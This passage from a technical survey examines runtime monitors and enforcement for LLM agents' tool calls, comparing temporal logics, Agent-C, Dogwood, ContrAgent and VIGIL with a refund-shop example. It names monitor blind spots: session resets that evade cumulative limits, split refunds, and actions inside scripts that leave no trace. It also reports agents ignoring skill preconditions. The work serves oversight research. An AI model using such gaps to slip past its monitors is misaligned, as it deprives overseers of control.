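A monitor could approximate the first rule without quantifiers by storing the current customer and comparing each lookup with the stored value. This works as long as a session has one customer, but a developer has to design new storage for every new relationship.

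In Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built for agents like the shop's, rule writers use ready-made clauses for these patterns. One of the policies they encode, from a benchmark of retail customer service, requires the agent to confirm the user's ID by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In their test of another guardrail system, a user asked to return a camera and the agent looked up the order without authenticating her. Their rule for the email route is a `before` clause with four parts:

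| Part of the clause | Content in the order-lookup rule |
|---|---|
| Restricted call | `get_order_details(order_id)` |
| Cases covered | `True`, so every such call |
| Call required earlier | `find_user_id_by_email`, with any email address |
| Condition linking the two | The earlier call found a user, the order exists, and its owner is that user |

Agent-C translates the clause into first-order logic by making time explicit. Let Tₜ be the tool called at time t, xₜ its argument and yₜ its output. Let owner and exists be functions that read the shop's database at time t. The rule becomes:

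∀t [ Tₜ = get_order_details → ∃t′ ( t′ < t ∧ Tₜ′ = find_user_id_by_email ∧ yₜ′ ≠ error ∧ owner(xₜ) = yₜ′ ∧ exists(xₜ) ) ]

If the search by email returns Ana's ID at time 1 and the agent requests Ana's order at time 2, then t′ = 1 satisfies everything in the inner brackets. If the agent requests Ben's order instead, the order's owner doesn't match the ID returned earlier, and no other t′ is available, so the call violates the rule. The earlier call must come strictly before the restricted one, whereas the operator O also includes the current position.

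The other main clauses have similar translations, where P and Q are tools and φ and ψ are conditions on their arguments:

| Clause | Translation |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | ∀t (Tₜ = P → φ(xₜ)) |
| Exists(P, φ) | ∃t (Tₜ = P ∧ φ(xₜ)) |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | ∀t (Tₜ = P ∧ φ(xₜ) → ∃t′ > t (Tₜ′ = Q ∧ ψ(xₜ′, xₜ))) |

R2 is then `Forall(issue_refund(amount = a), a <= 100)`. For R3, an `After` clause can require a call to `send_confirmation` with the same refund number. Agent-C adds a special event that marks the end of the trace and lets no tool call follow it, so that "after" has a last possible moment.

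An `After` clause can test arguments but not outputs, because the output of a future call doesn't exist yet. A confirmation call therefore satisfies R3 even if it fails because the email address is wrong. Only `Before` can use the results of earlier calls, so the `After` clause can't check the refund's output either, and it requires a confirmation even if the payment failed.

Access to the database is an advantage over a language limited to the trace, because the trace may not show who owns an order. Tool developers have to supply the functions that read the database, and Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data in the meantime. A rule that uses these functions may still not cover the whole policy. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the published condition accepts the original method or any payment name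 containing "gift_card". That condition alone doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer.

A rule about a longer sequence can restrict the order of its steps or require the steps to happen. Suppose the shop combines "a lookup before every refund" with "an identification before every lookup". A refund then needs all three steps in order, but a lookup needs an identification even in a session without refunds. The shop wants that anyway because of R1. In other cases the extra restriction could be a mistake, so Agent-C has a separate clause, `Seq`, for a sequence that must occur. `Seq` would be wrong for R1 because a session with no lookup would fail.

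### Session history in Amazon's policies

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which adds temporal conditions to Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes how its agent service records the events of a session and evaluates the conditions on each request. With shortened names again, the shop could write R1 like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"look_up_order", resource)
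when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"verify_identity"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.matched: true,
    output.customerId: context.input.customerId }
};
```

The operator `formerly within 1h` is O with a time limit. The last line checks that the customer in the current request is the same as in the earlier reply. This policy is still weaker than Agent-C's rule, because the agent fills in the request and could send Ana's ID with Ben's order number. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. Similarly, a safer policy for the shop would let a tool list Ana's orders and then permit lookups only of orders on that list.

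According to InfoQ, Dogwood turns each temporal condition into an ordinary Cedar field and fills it in from the event history. The shop had to supply this kind of field by hand for Cedar, but Dogwood computes it from a formula. This is more convenient but provides less assurance, because Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions. AWS gives this limitation as its reason for creating a separate language.

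Dogwood can't yet express R3, since rules about what must eventually happen are only on its roadmap. The shop could get part of the way by forbidding a new refund while the last one is unconfirmed:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"send_confirmation"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 24h Action::"issue_refund"::response{ eventResource: resource }
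};
```

The first refund goes through because no earlier refund exists, and the second has to wait for a confirmation. Nothing forces the agent to confirm the last refund of the session. If the agent closes the session through a tool, the same condition can also block that call until the last refund is confirmed.

R2 lets the agent pay out $140 as two refunds of $70, a gap that Dogwood's totals address. AWS's example adds up the transfers of the last five minutes, including the one under review, and forbids that transfer if it brings the total to 3,000. The same rule with a limit of $100 would allow the shop's first $70 refund and block the second.

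Rule writers have to choose between counting requests and counting completed responses. In an AWS example that InfoQ reports, an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A policy that adds up responses allows all three because none has finished yet, while a policy that adds up requests denies the third. But a rule that requires a one-minute wait between transfers should check responses. The history includes the current request, so a check for recent requests would always find one and block every transfer.

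On AWS's service, a temporal condition can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session. The caller supplies the session's ID, and AWS warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session. An agent or customer that controls the ID could avoid the shop's $100 total this way, so a hard limit on payouts also needs a check in the payment system.

### Deadlines and margins

"Eventually" is a weak promise to a customer waiting for a message. Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to the operators of LTL. Bouyer and colleagues (2017) give the example G(problem → F≤5min repair), which requires a repair within five minutes of every problem. For the shop, a limit of 60 seconds gives:

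G(refund → F≤60s confirm)

The formula F≤60s confirm holds at position i if a confirmation occurs at i or later and its timestamp is at most 60 seconds after that of i. If the first confirmation arrives after 70 seconds, the trace satisfies R3 but violates this timed version. Checking the timed version requires reliable timestamps in the trace, and a monitor needs its own clock to detect that a deadline has passed when no new events arrive.

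Metric first-order temporal logic combines time limits with quantifiers over data, and Dogwood is based on a subset of it. Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider, in *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types*, point out that the logic handles structured data poorly because users need complicated encodings for properties of lists or trees. The rule "refund no item twice" would need such an encoding if each refund carried a list of items. Their paper extends the logic with a small functional programming language to avoid these encodings.

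A verdict of true or false also hides how close a system came to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, describes quantities that vary over time, such as a car's speed. Later work added a *robustness value*, written ρ, which measures the margin by which a formula holds. For a limit c on a quantity v, the value at time t is:

ρ(v ≤ c, t) = c − v(t)

"Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value over its time interval and F takes the largest. The formula holds if the result is positive and fails if it is negative. If the result is zero, the formula may either hold or fail.

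Take a speed limit of 50 km/h over three seconds, G[0,3](v ≤ 50), with one measurement per second:

| Time (s) | Speed (km/h) | Margin, 50 − v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 8 |
| 1 | 47 | 3 |
| 2 | 49 | 1 |
| 3 | 44 | 6 |

The smallest margin is 1, so the rule holds by 1 km/h. If every measurement is off by less than 1 km/h, the verdict on these four moments can't change. A speed of 53 at second 2 would give a margin of −3. The table doesn't show the speed between measurements, which might have been higher.

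For F, suppose a car must slow to 20 km/h within three seconds of detecting a pedestrian, and its speeds during that time are 45, 33, 24 and 18 km/h. The margins are −25, −13, −4 and 2. The largest is 2, so the car meets the requirement by 2 km/h.

For the shop, a refund of $40 satisfies R2 with a margin of $60. R1 has no comparable margin, because there is no natural distance between an identified customer and an unidentified one. Rules with different units are also hard to combine, since "and" would take the smaller of $60 and 1 km/h. Robustness therefore suits vehicles and robots better than most tool calls.

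### Rules about more than one run

A rule in any of the languages so far applies to one sequence of events, while a rule in computation tree logic (CTL) applies to the tree of ways in which a system could continue. CTL puts A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") in front of each temporal operator. R3 becomes AG(refund → AF confirm), which means that on every path, every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation.

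The CTL quantifier E lets a rule require that something remain possible, which LTL can't express. For example, AG EF human means that the agent can always still reach a human colleague, though it may never do so. The LTL formula F human would require a handover in every session. A log of one session isn't enough to check the CTL rule, because it doesn't contain the other paths the agent could have taken.

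Checking CTL therefore requires a model. Nikolaou and colleagues build one by translating the agent's plan, which is a restricted Python program, into a finite-state machine. One of their policies, written for a security team, requires that on all paths, if a computer's name came from untrusted text, the agent confirms the computer before isolating it from the network. They acknowledge that a linear-time logic would have been enough for their examples.

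The model treats each loop as a free choice between another round and leaving, so it can contain paths that the program would never follow. For rules that use only the quantifier A, these extra paths can at worst cause a false alarm. For AG EF human, which also contains an E, they could hide a violation, because the only path to a human might be one that the program can't follow.

Some requirements compare runs. Suppose the shop keeps a secret fraud score for each customer, and the agent's answers must not depend on it. Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements a general definition. A property is a set of traces, and a *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, so it judges all the runs of a system together. HyperLTL, a later extension of LTL, can name several traces in one formula:

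∀π ∀π′ ( G(question_π = question_π′) → G(answer_π = answer_π′) )

Any two runs π and π′ with the same questions must have the same answers. The formula doesn't include the score, so the score can differ between the two runs.

No monitor that reads a single trace can decide this rule. In one possible session, the score is low, the customer asks whether she can return a lamp, and the agent answers "yes". An agent that would answer "yes" whatever the score obeys the rule, and an agent that would answer "yes" only when the score is low breaks it, but both can produce this session. The monitor receives the same trace from both, so it has to give both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

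A monitor that stores many sessions can find a violation if two of them have matching questions and different answers. It can't confirm the rule, because a violating pair may not have occurred yet. A language model may also answer the same question differently by chance, so a tester would have to repeat the conversation many times with each score and compare how often each answer appears. This tests a statistical version of the rule.

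The same issue arises in automated fact-checking. One question in *SoK* is whether a system would give a reworded claim the same verdict. A single verdict can't show this, however good its explanation.

Developers often replace a comparison between runs with a stricter rule about one run. InfoQ lists an example among the constraints that teams want for agents, which is to stop contacting outside parties after handling confidential data:

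G(contact_outside → ¬O read_confidential)

A past-time monitor can check this easily. If the agent can get the data only by reading it through a recorded tool, no later message can reveal it. But the rule also blocks messages unrelated to the data.

The table compares what each language can express. "Own code" means a developer has to write code outside the rule to handle the history or the comparison.

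| Language | Limit on one event (R2) | Earlier event required (R1) | Later event required (R3) | Data matched across events | Time and quantities | More than one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Yes | Own code | Own code, at the end of the task | Own code | Own code | No |
| Cedar | Yes | Own code adds a field to the request | No | Own code adds a field to the request | Amounts in the request | No |
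| Datalog | Yes | Yes, from a stored log | After the session closes | Yes | Yes, if the log stores them | Only if the log covers several runs |
| Finite-trace LTL | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the end of the run | No | Order only | No |
| Past-time LTL | Yes | Yes | As a check on closing | No | Order only | No |
| Agent-C | Yes | Yes | Yes, for calls but not their results | Yes | Amounts, no deadlines | No |
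| Dogwood | Yes | Yes, up to 24 hours back on AWS | No | Yes | Time windows, counts, totals | No |
| Metric first-order temporal logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deadlines | No |
| Signal temporal logic | Yes, with a margin | Yes | Yes | No | Deadlines and margins | No |
| CTL | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Order only | Possible futures in a model |
| HyperLTL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only between runs | Order only | Comparisons between runs |

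## How a monitor reaches a verdict during a run

A temporal formula describes a whole run, but a monitor has to report while the run is still going. If the monitor treated the events so far as the complete run, it would report every refund as a violation of R3 until the confirmation arrived. If it waited for the session to close, it would report a $150 refund only after the money had been sent.

The monitor therefore has to work out from the events so far whether the run can still satisfy or violate the formula. A *bad prefix* of a formula is a finite beginning of a run after which every continuation violates the formula. For example, any prefix that contains a $150 refund is bad for R2. A *good prefix* is one after which every continuation satisfies the formula. A safety property is one for which every violating run has a bad prefix.

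### What the events so far can settle

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use these prefixes, an idea they credit to Kupferman and Vardi (2001), to define three verdicts:

- **True**, if the events so far form a good prefix.
- **False**, if they form a bad prefix.
- **Inconclusive**, or "?", if they form neither.

They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead its users, who need to know whether a rule could still fail. Their example has the same form as ¬lookup U identified, the over-strict version of R1. If the agent identifies the customer before any lookup, the formula is true whatever happens later. If the agent has only said hello, the formula could still turn out true or false.

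A monitor can't work out the verdict on a formula by combining the verdicts on its parts. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) explains why with a pair of formulas, adapted here to the shop. Before the first event, "F confirm" and "F ¬confirm" are both inconclusive ("?"), but "F confirm ∨ F ¬confirm" is already true because the first event will either be a confirmation or not. "F confirm ∨ F refund" also joins two inconclusive parts, but it is inconclusive as a whole. The paper treats "?" as the absence of a truth value and recovers a part-by-part definition by assigning sets of traces to each formula instead of single verdicts.

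"Inconclusive" also hides a difference that the shop cares about. R3 gets this verdict in a session with no refunds and in a session where a customer is waiting for a confirmation. For runs that end, a monitor can separate the two cases by also evaluating the formula as if the run stopped now. That gives four verdicts:

| Verdict | If the run stopped now | If the run continues |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently true | The formula holds | It will hold whatever follows |
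| Currently true | The formula holds | It could still fail |
| Currently false | The formula fails | It could still hold |
| Permanently false | The formula fails | It will fail whatever follows |

*LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) defines these verdicts precisely for finite-trace LTL, and ContrAgent, the supervision system of Xiao and colleagues, uses them. On a session where the agent makes a proper refund and then proposes one that is too large, the shop's rules get these verdicts:

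| Event | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent identifies the customer | Permanently true | Currently true | Currently true |
| The agent looks up an order | Permanently true | Currently true | Currently true |
| The agent refunds $60 | Permanently true | Currently true | Currently false |
| The agent sends a confirmation | Permanently true | Currently true | Currently true |
| The agent proposes a refund of $150 | Permanently true | Permanently false | Currently false |

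The last row includes the proposed call. Once the monitor rejects it, R2 and R3 go back to "currently true".

R1 is settled after one event. "O identified" stays true for the rest of the session, so no later lookup can break the rule and the monitor could stop checking it. The stricter rule that matches each order to its owner is never settled this way, because the agent could always look up someone else's order next.

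Now suppose the session closes right after the $60 refund. Until then, the verdicts are those in the third row. Once the session closes, no continuation is left, so the current verdicts become final. R1 and R2 hold, and R3 fails. No event in the trace broke R3, so the monitor could not have reported a violation earlier. Xiao and colleagues prove that safety rules don't need this final check, because a completed run violates a safety rule exactly when the verdict has become permanently false at some prefix.

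### Rules that no prefix can settle

Amjad and colleagues prefer to keep the infinite-trace reading even for monitoring, because the system keeps running after the observation stops. That reasoning fits an agent that handles refunds from a queue all year round, but not a customer-service session, which does end.

No monitor can settle R3 on such an unending run. Because R3 is a liveness property, every prefix can still lead to a run that satisfies it, but it can also lead to a violation if the agent next issues a refund and never sends another confirmation. Every prefix is therefore inconclusive, even after a million properly confirmed refunds.

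An *ugly prefix* is one that no finite continuation can make good or bad. An inconclusive prefix is not necessarily ugly, as *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) shows with the formula p U q. While p holds and q has not yet occurred, the verdict is "?", but a single event can settle it. For R3, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) calls a formula with ugly prefixes *non-monitorable*.

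Being monitorable is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Bauer and colleagues reject the popular belief that monitors suit only safety properties, and show that the monitorable properties include others. Consider this rule:

G(refund → amount ≤ 100) ∨ F signoff

One example rule requires that either no refund ever exceeds $100 or a manager signs off at some point. A sign-off would make any prefix good, so the rule has no ugly prefixes and is monitorable. But on an unending run it has no bad prefixes either, because a sign-off could always still come. The monitor can therefore report success but never a violation, so it is of little use for stopping an agent.

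The usual repair is a deadline, which makes R3 a safety property and so gives every violation a bad prefix that the monitor can report. With a limit of two events, the rule becomes:

G(refund → (confirm ∨ X confirm ∨ X X confirm))

The repaired rule is stricter than R3. If the agent issues a refund, looks up two more orders for the same customer and then confirms, it satisfies R3 but violates the new rule. The shop has to decide whether that behavior is wrong. A longer deadline would allow it, but the monitor would then take longer to detect a missing confirmation.

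Counting events also fails to catch an agent that stops acting. An agent that issues a refund and then does nothing for an hour has still used none of its two allowed events. A clock deadline, such as the earlier 60-second limit, catches this. For such rules, Bauer and colleagues extend the three verdicts to a timed version of LTL in *Monitoring of real-time properties*.

### Compiling the formula into an automaton

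Once the verdicts have a definition, a program still has to compute them. One way is to do the hard work before the run starts and compile the formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive. R1 needs three states:

| State | Verdict | Next event identifies the customer | Next event is a lookup | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Currently true | Go to Cleared | Go to Broken | Stay |
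| Cleared | Permanently true | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Broken | Permanently false | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The compiler finds the verdict for each state by checking which states the automaton can still reach. The automaton can never leave Cleared or Broken. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls these trap states, and every final verdict has one. R3 needs only two states, "nothing pending" and "confirmation pending". The automaton can always move between them, so neither verdict is permanent.

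For infinite runs, the construction starts with two automata, one for the formula and one for its negation. The events so far form a bad prefix if the formula's automaton can no longer accept any continuation of them, and a good prefix if the negation's automaton cannot. A standard procedure then merges the two automata into one machine with three outputs.

At run time, the monitor uses very little computation and memory because it looks up one transition per event and stores only its current state. Bauer and colleagues prove that the monitor they construct reports its verdict as early as possible. No deterministic monitor for the same formula has fewer states.

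The weak point is the monitor's size, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025). A function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ exceeds four billion at n = 5. Monitors for ordinary rules are much smaller. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for the LTL formulas in a well-known collection of real specifications, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

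An automaton of this kind reads only true and false values. It can track whether a refund is pending, but tracking which refunds are pending would require a separate state for each possible set of refund numbers, and there is no limit to the number of sets.

### Rewriting the formula after each event

*Progression* avoids building the whole machine. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Write φ′ for the result of rewriting φ with the current event. The rules are:

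| Formula | Becomes |
|---|---|
| p | true or false, depending on the event |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

"Not", "and" and "or" stay in place while the monitor rewrites the parts inside them. Here is R3 when the agent refunds $60. At this event "refund" is true and "confirm" is false, so G(refund → F confirm) becomes:

(true → (false ∨ F confirm)) ∧ G(refund → F confirm)

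This simplifies to:

F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm)

The first half is the obligation that the refund created, and the second half is the original rule for the rest of the session. If the agent looks up another order, the formula stays the same. If the agent sends a confirmation, "F confirm" becomes true and drops out, leaving R3 in its original form. If the session closes first, the monitor evaluates the remaining formula, finds "F confirm" unmet and reports a failure.

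A second refund before the confirmation adds another copy of "F confirm", so if the monitor didn't simplify its formula by deleting duplicates, the formula would grow with every refund. The same method could handle a rule about numbered refunds. Refund 17 would leave "F confirm(17)" in the formula, which would then grow only with the number of refunds still waiting for confirmation.

ContrAgent uses progression, so the remaining formula replaces the automaton's state. The computation needed to process an event doesn't depend on how long the session has lasted. On SOPBench, with 38 to 65 rule sets loaded, Xiao and colleagues measured a median of 0.097 milliseconds per call on a laptop, and 99% of calls took no more than 0.272 milliseconds. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, the median was 0.592 milliseconds with 43 rule sets. These times include grounding.

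They also acknowledge a drawback. When the remaining formula simplifies to false, the violation is real, but the report can come later than the first bad prefix. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent sends no confirmations to a customer who has opted out of messages, and joins it to R3 in one formula. The agent issues a refund, and the customer then opts out. The remaining formula now includes:

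F confirm ∧ G ¬confirm

No continuation can satisfy both halves, so the prefix is bad. A simplifier that only removes duplicates and the constants "true" and "false" doesn't detect the conflict, so it reports a violation only when the agent sends a confirmation or the session closes.

Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives the exact three-valued verdict if the simplifier is powerful enough. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes that computing the exact verdict is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The paper also gives a version that runs in polynomial time, but it can't recognise every formula that must be true or must be false. For R1 to R3, simple rewriting is enough. In R2, for example, the $150 refund immediately makes "refund → amount ≤ 100" false, which makes the whole formula false. Late reports are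 a danger mainly when one formula combines several demands that can conflict.

### Updating past-time operators

For a rule that looks backwards, the monitor needs neither an automaton nor rewriting. Cohen and Peled, in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, set out the classic algorithm. The monitor keeps two bits for every part of the formula: its value at the current event (*now*) and its value at the event before (*pre*). When an event arrives, the old *now* becomes *pre*, and the monitor works out the new values from the smallest parts upwards:

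now(p S q) = now(q) ∨ (now(p) ∧ pre(p S q))

now(O p) = now(p) ∨ pre(O p)

now(Y p) = pre(p)

The first line means that "p since q" holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and "p since q" held at the previous step. The only history the monitor needs to store for this rule is one bit recording whether "p since q" held at the previous step.

The shop's rule that each manager's approval covers one refund, G(refund → Y(¬refund S approve)), shows how this works. Let A stand for ¬refund S approve, which means "an unused approval exists". If a manager approves once and the agent then issues two refunds, the monitor computes:

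| Event | A a moment ago | A now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager approves | False | True | No refund, so nothing to check |
| The agent issues a refund | True | False | Allowed |
| The agent issues another refund | False | False | Violation |

The refund uses up the approval because "¬refund" is false at that event, which makes A false. The monitor doesn't store a list of approvals, and it can discard each event once it has updated its bits. For each event, it performs one small step per part of the formula, however long the session is.

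For rules of the form "always, some condition on the past", the report is never late if the run is allowed to stop at any point. As long as the condition has held at every event so far, stopping now would satisfy the rule, so the prefix can't be bad. But the algorithm doesn't detect when a rule has become permanently true, so it would keep evaluating R1 for the whole session, which takes negligible computation.

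To handle data, a monitor can replace each bit with a table of the values for which that part of the formula holds, such as the customers the agent has identified. These tables can grow during the session. This method works for R3 only in the version that checks for an unconfirmed refund when the session closes.

### Turning the trace into a solver query

The monitor in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the whole trace and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula over numbers, strings or other data can be true. It is designed for agents that use *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools from third parties.

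When the agent proposes a call, VIGIL turns the trace so far into typed events. Each event has an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened record of the output. A file read looks the same whether the agent used a shell command or a dedicated tool. Rules then use six ready-made forms, in which P, Q and B are patterns that pick out events:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
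| abs(P) | P never happens |
| prec(P, Q) | Q comes before every P |
| resp(P, Q) | Q comes after every P |
| bresp with bound ℓ | Q comes within the next ℓ events after every P |
| rslv(P, Q) | The last P has been resolved by Q when the run ends |
| until(P, Q, B) | After P, no B happens until Q has happened |

R1 is a `prec` rule, R3 is a `resp` rule, and `bresp` gives R3 a deadline counted in events. Two patterns can share a variable, so the shop could require that the customer in a lookup be the one the agent identified. R2 is an `abs` rule, but it is slightly awkward to write because patterns can test whether a value belongs to a set or matches some text, but not whether it is greater than a limit. The rule therefore has to list the amounts in the run that are over the limit.

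Suppose event 1 identifies Ana and event 2 looks up an order for Ben. VIGIL gives the solver these facts:

customer(1) = Ana, customer(2) = Ben, event 1 comes before event 2

For event 2, the rule requires an earlier identification of the same customer. Event 1 is the only candidate, so the requirement is customer(1) = customer(2). The solver finds that the facts contradict this requirement, so the trace violates the rule. It also returns a smallest set of conditions that causes the contradiction. Each condition belongs to one event, so VIGIL can identify event 2 as the call to block.

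The facts determine every value in the formula, so an ordinary program could evaluate it and reach the same verdict. The solver is useful mainly for the explanation, though it also provides one procedure for every form of rule.

VIGIL assumes that anything missing from the trace didn't happen. 

As in Datalog, judging open obligations on an unfinished trace would make every new refund violate R3. VIGIL avoids this by checking prohibitions and preconditions on the trace so far and leaving open obligations until the run ends. Li and colleagues don't describe an exception for `bresp`. If VIGIL treats it like the other obligations, it reports a missed deadline only at the end of the run, long after the first bad prefix.

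The query gets larger as the run goes on. A `prec` rule may have to compare each event with all earlier ones, which is up to 45 pairs for 10 events and 4,950 for 100. The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Work per event | Memory | Data | Late reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | One lookup | Current state, plus a table that can be very large | True or false values | None |
| Progression | Depends on the remaining formula | The remaining formula | True or false values, or more with extra rewriting rules | If the simplifier misses a contradiction |
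| Past-time update | One step per part of the formula | Two bits per part | True or false values, or tables of values | None for "always" rules on runs that may stop at any point |
| SMT query in VIGIL | A query over the trace so far | The whole trace | Arguments, outputs and values shared between events | Possible for missed deadlines |

The past-time update is the simplest choice for R1 and R2 as they stand, and a two-state automaton is enough for R3. The solver becomes attractive when the shop has many rules that match values across events and wants an explanation with each alarm.

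### VIGIL's results

Li and colleagues illustrate the kind of violation they want to detect with an example from self-driving car software. An agent estimates how the car's own camera moved, uses the estimate to pick out moving objects in the video, and passes the result on. The specification requires every intermediate result to be checked before another skill uses it. In the recorded run, the agent checked the final output but never the motion estimate. This broke the rule, even though each call was acceptable on its own and the final output passed its format check.

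For the main test, they collected 152 runs from two benchmarks of agent skills and labelled 72 as violations and 80 as harmless. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with Progent, which restricts an agent to a list of permitted calls, and with a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, that judged the whole trace:

| System | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
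| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10%, but 8 out of 80 is exactly 10%.

The test favours a system that reads traces, because Li and colleagues kept a violation only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events from the trace. They also gave AgentSpec no memory of earlier events, although a developer can write AgentSpec conditions that search the session's history. The result is good evidence that rules about single calls miss violations that depend on history, but weaker evidence of how AgentSpec would perform with such conditions.

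On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's lead was almost zero. On AgentDojo, its F1 score, which combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 94.2%, compared with 94.1% for the language model. On SafeAgentBench, which tests agents that plan physical tasks, VIGIL scored 96.3% and AgentSpec 96.0%.

VIGIL's errors came from outside the solver. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file. The rule required an integrity check between the two steps, but both happened inside the script and left no events in the trace. In one false alarm, the language model that translates written policies into rules dropped "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. Grounding mattered most, and the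 share of violations found fell from 95.8% to 63.9% when Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts arguments from commands.

VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per trace on average, of which the language model spent 4.05 seconds translating the policy and the solver took 0.27 seconds. Storing the translated rules could avoid most of the delay. The solver's time alone is still hundreds of times longer than ContrAgent's median per call, although the two systems ran different rules on different machines.

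Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 sessions with skills from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks, replacing outside tools with stand-ins that only logged the calls. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, of which the researchers confirmed 34. One Databricks skill tells the agent to stop if the company's command-line tool is older than a certain version. The agent's version check didn't return the expected result, but the agent ran the commands anyway, which breaks a `prec` rule of the same form as R1. In a case that NVIDIA acknowledged, the skill didn't limit retries, and the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. Nobody labelled the 172 sessions without an alarm, so the study gives no estimate of how many violations VIGIL missed.

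## Blocking or replacing an action that breaks a rule

After a monitor detects a violation, the shop still has to decide what to do. *Enforcement* means acting on a monitor's verdict by blocking, replacing or delaying an action. Blocking the refund is enough to enforce R2, but R3 is harder to enforce because the agent breaks it by leaving something out.

### What blocking can achieve

A monitor that can only halt the run can enforce only safety properties, as Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

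The monitor has access only to the steps the system has taken so far, called the prefix, and not to later steps or other possible runs. Whether it halts a run therefore depends only on the prefix, so if it halts one run at some prefix, it would halt every other run that begins the same way. The runs it allows are those with no rejected prefix, and a set of that kind is a safety property.

R1 and R2 fit this description. For R3, suppose the agent proposes a $40 refund. If the monitor allows the refund, the agent may close the session without sending a confirmation. If the monitor halts the run before the refund, it also stops every session in which the agent would have sent the confirmation. Halting just after the refund is worse, because the agent then never sends the confirmation.

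An enforcer has to meet two demands, usually called soundness and transparency:

- **Soundness.** Whatever gets through complies with the rules.
- **Transparency.** If a run already complies, the enforcer leaves it alone.

A sound monitor isn't much use unless it is also transparent. A monitor that blocks every tool call is sound for all three of the shop's rules, but it prevents the agent from helping anyone.

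Schneider also considered a monitor that replaces a forbidden step with an acceptable one, and judged this "not materially different" from halting. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a more flexible monitor, the edit automaton. It reads the proposed actions one at a time and can terminate the run, suppress an action while the run continues, or insert an action of its own. It can also delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

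A delay is enough to enforce R3:

| The agent proposes | The monitor lets through | The monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A refund of $40 | Nothing | The refund |
| A lookup of another order | Nothing | The refund and the lookup |
| A confirmation | The refund, the lookup and the confirmation | Nothing |

Wherever this run stops, the actions that got through satisfy R3. If a session has a proper confirmation, all its actions get through in their original order, only delayed. If the confirmation never comes, the refund is never issued. The monitor has enforced a liveness property, which a halting monitor can't do.

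However, the theory treats actions as symbols in a list, while an LLM agent reads the result of each call before it chooses the next. While the monitor holds the refund, the payment service returns no result, so the agent can't truthfully confirm the refund. The shop would do better with an insertion, where the monitor sends a standard confirmation itself if the agent tries to close a session with an unconfirmed refund, and then lets the session close. This works because the monitor can fill in the refund number and amount, but it wouldn't work for an apology that has to fit the conversation.

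Some events are also beyond any monitor's control. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and work out which policies remain enforceable. For example, the 60-second version of R3 is a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce it, because halting the agent doesn't stop the clock. Enforcing it requires a monitor that can act before the deadline, for instance by inserting a confirmation after 59 seconds.

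A tool's reply is another event that the monitor can't prevent. ContrAgent can withhold a reply from the agent if the reply breaks a condition that the rule assumes, but Xiao and colleagues point out that this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

Stopping a robot or vehicle can be dangerous, for example if a car stops in the fast lane. Engineers therefore add a *backup controller*. The main controller proposes each input to the machine, and a monitor checks whether any trajectory that could follow contains a bad prefix of the specification. If one does, the backup controller takes over with a sequence of inputs that keeps the machine safe from then on. The monitor has to detect the danger while the backup can still succeed, so engineers need a model of how the machine moves. The shop's nearest equivalent is a handover to a human colleague, which is safe only if one is available.

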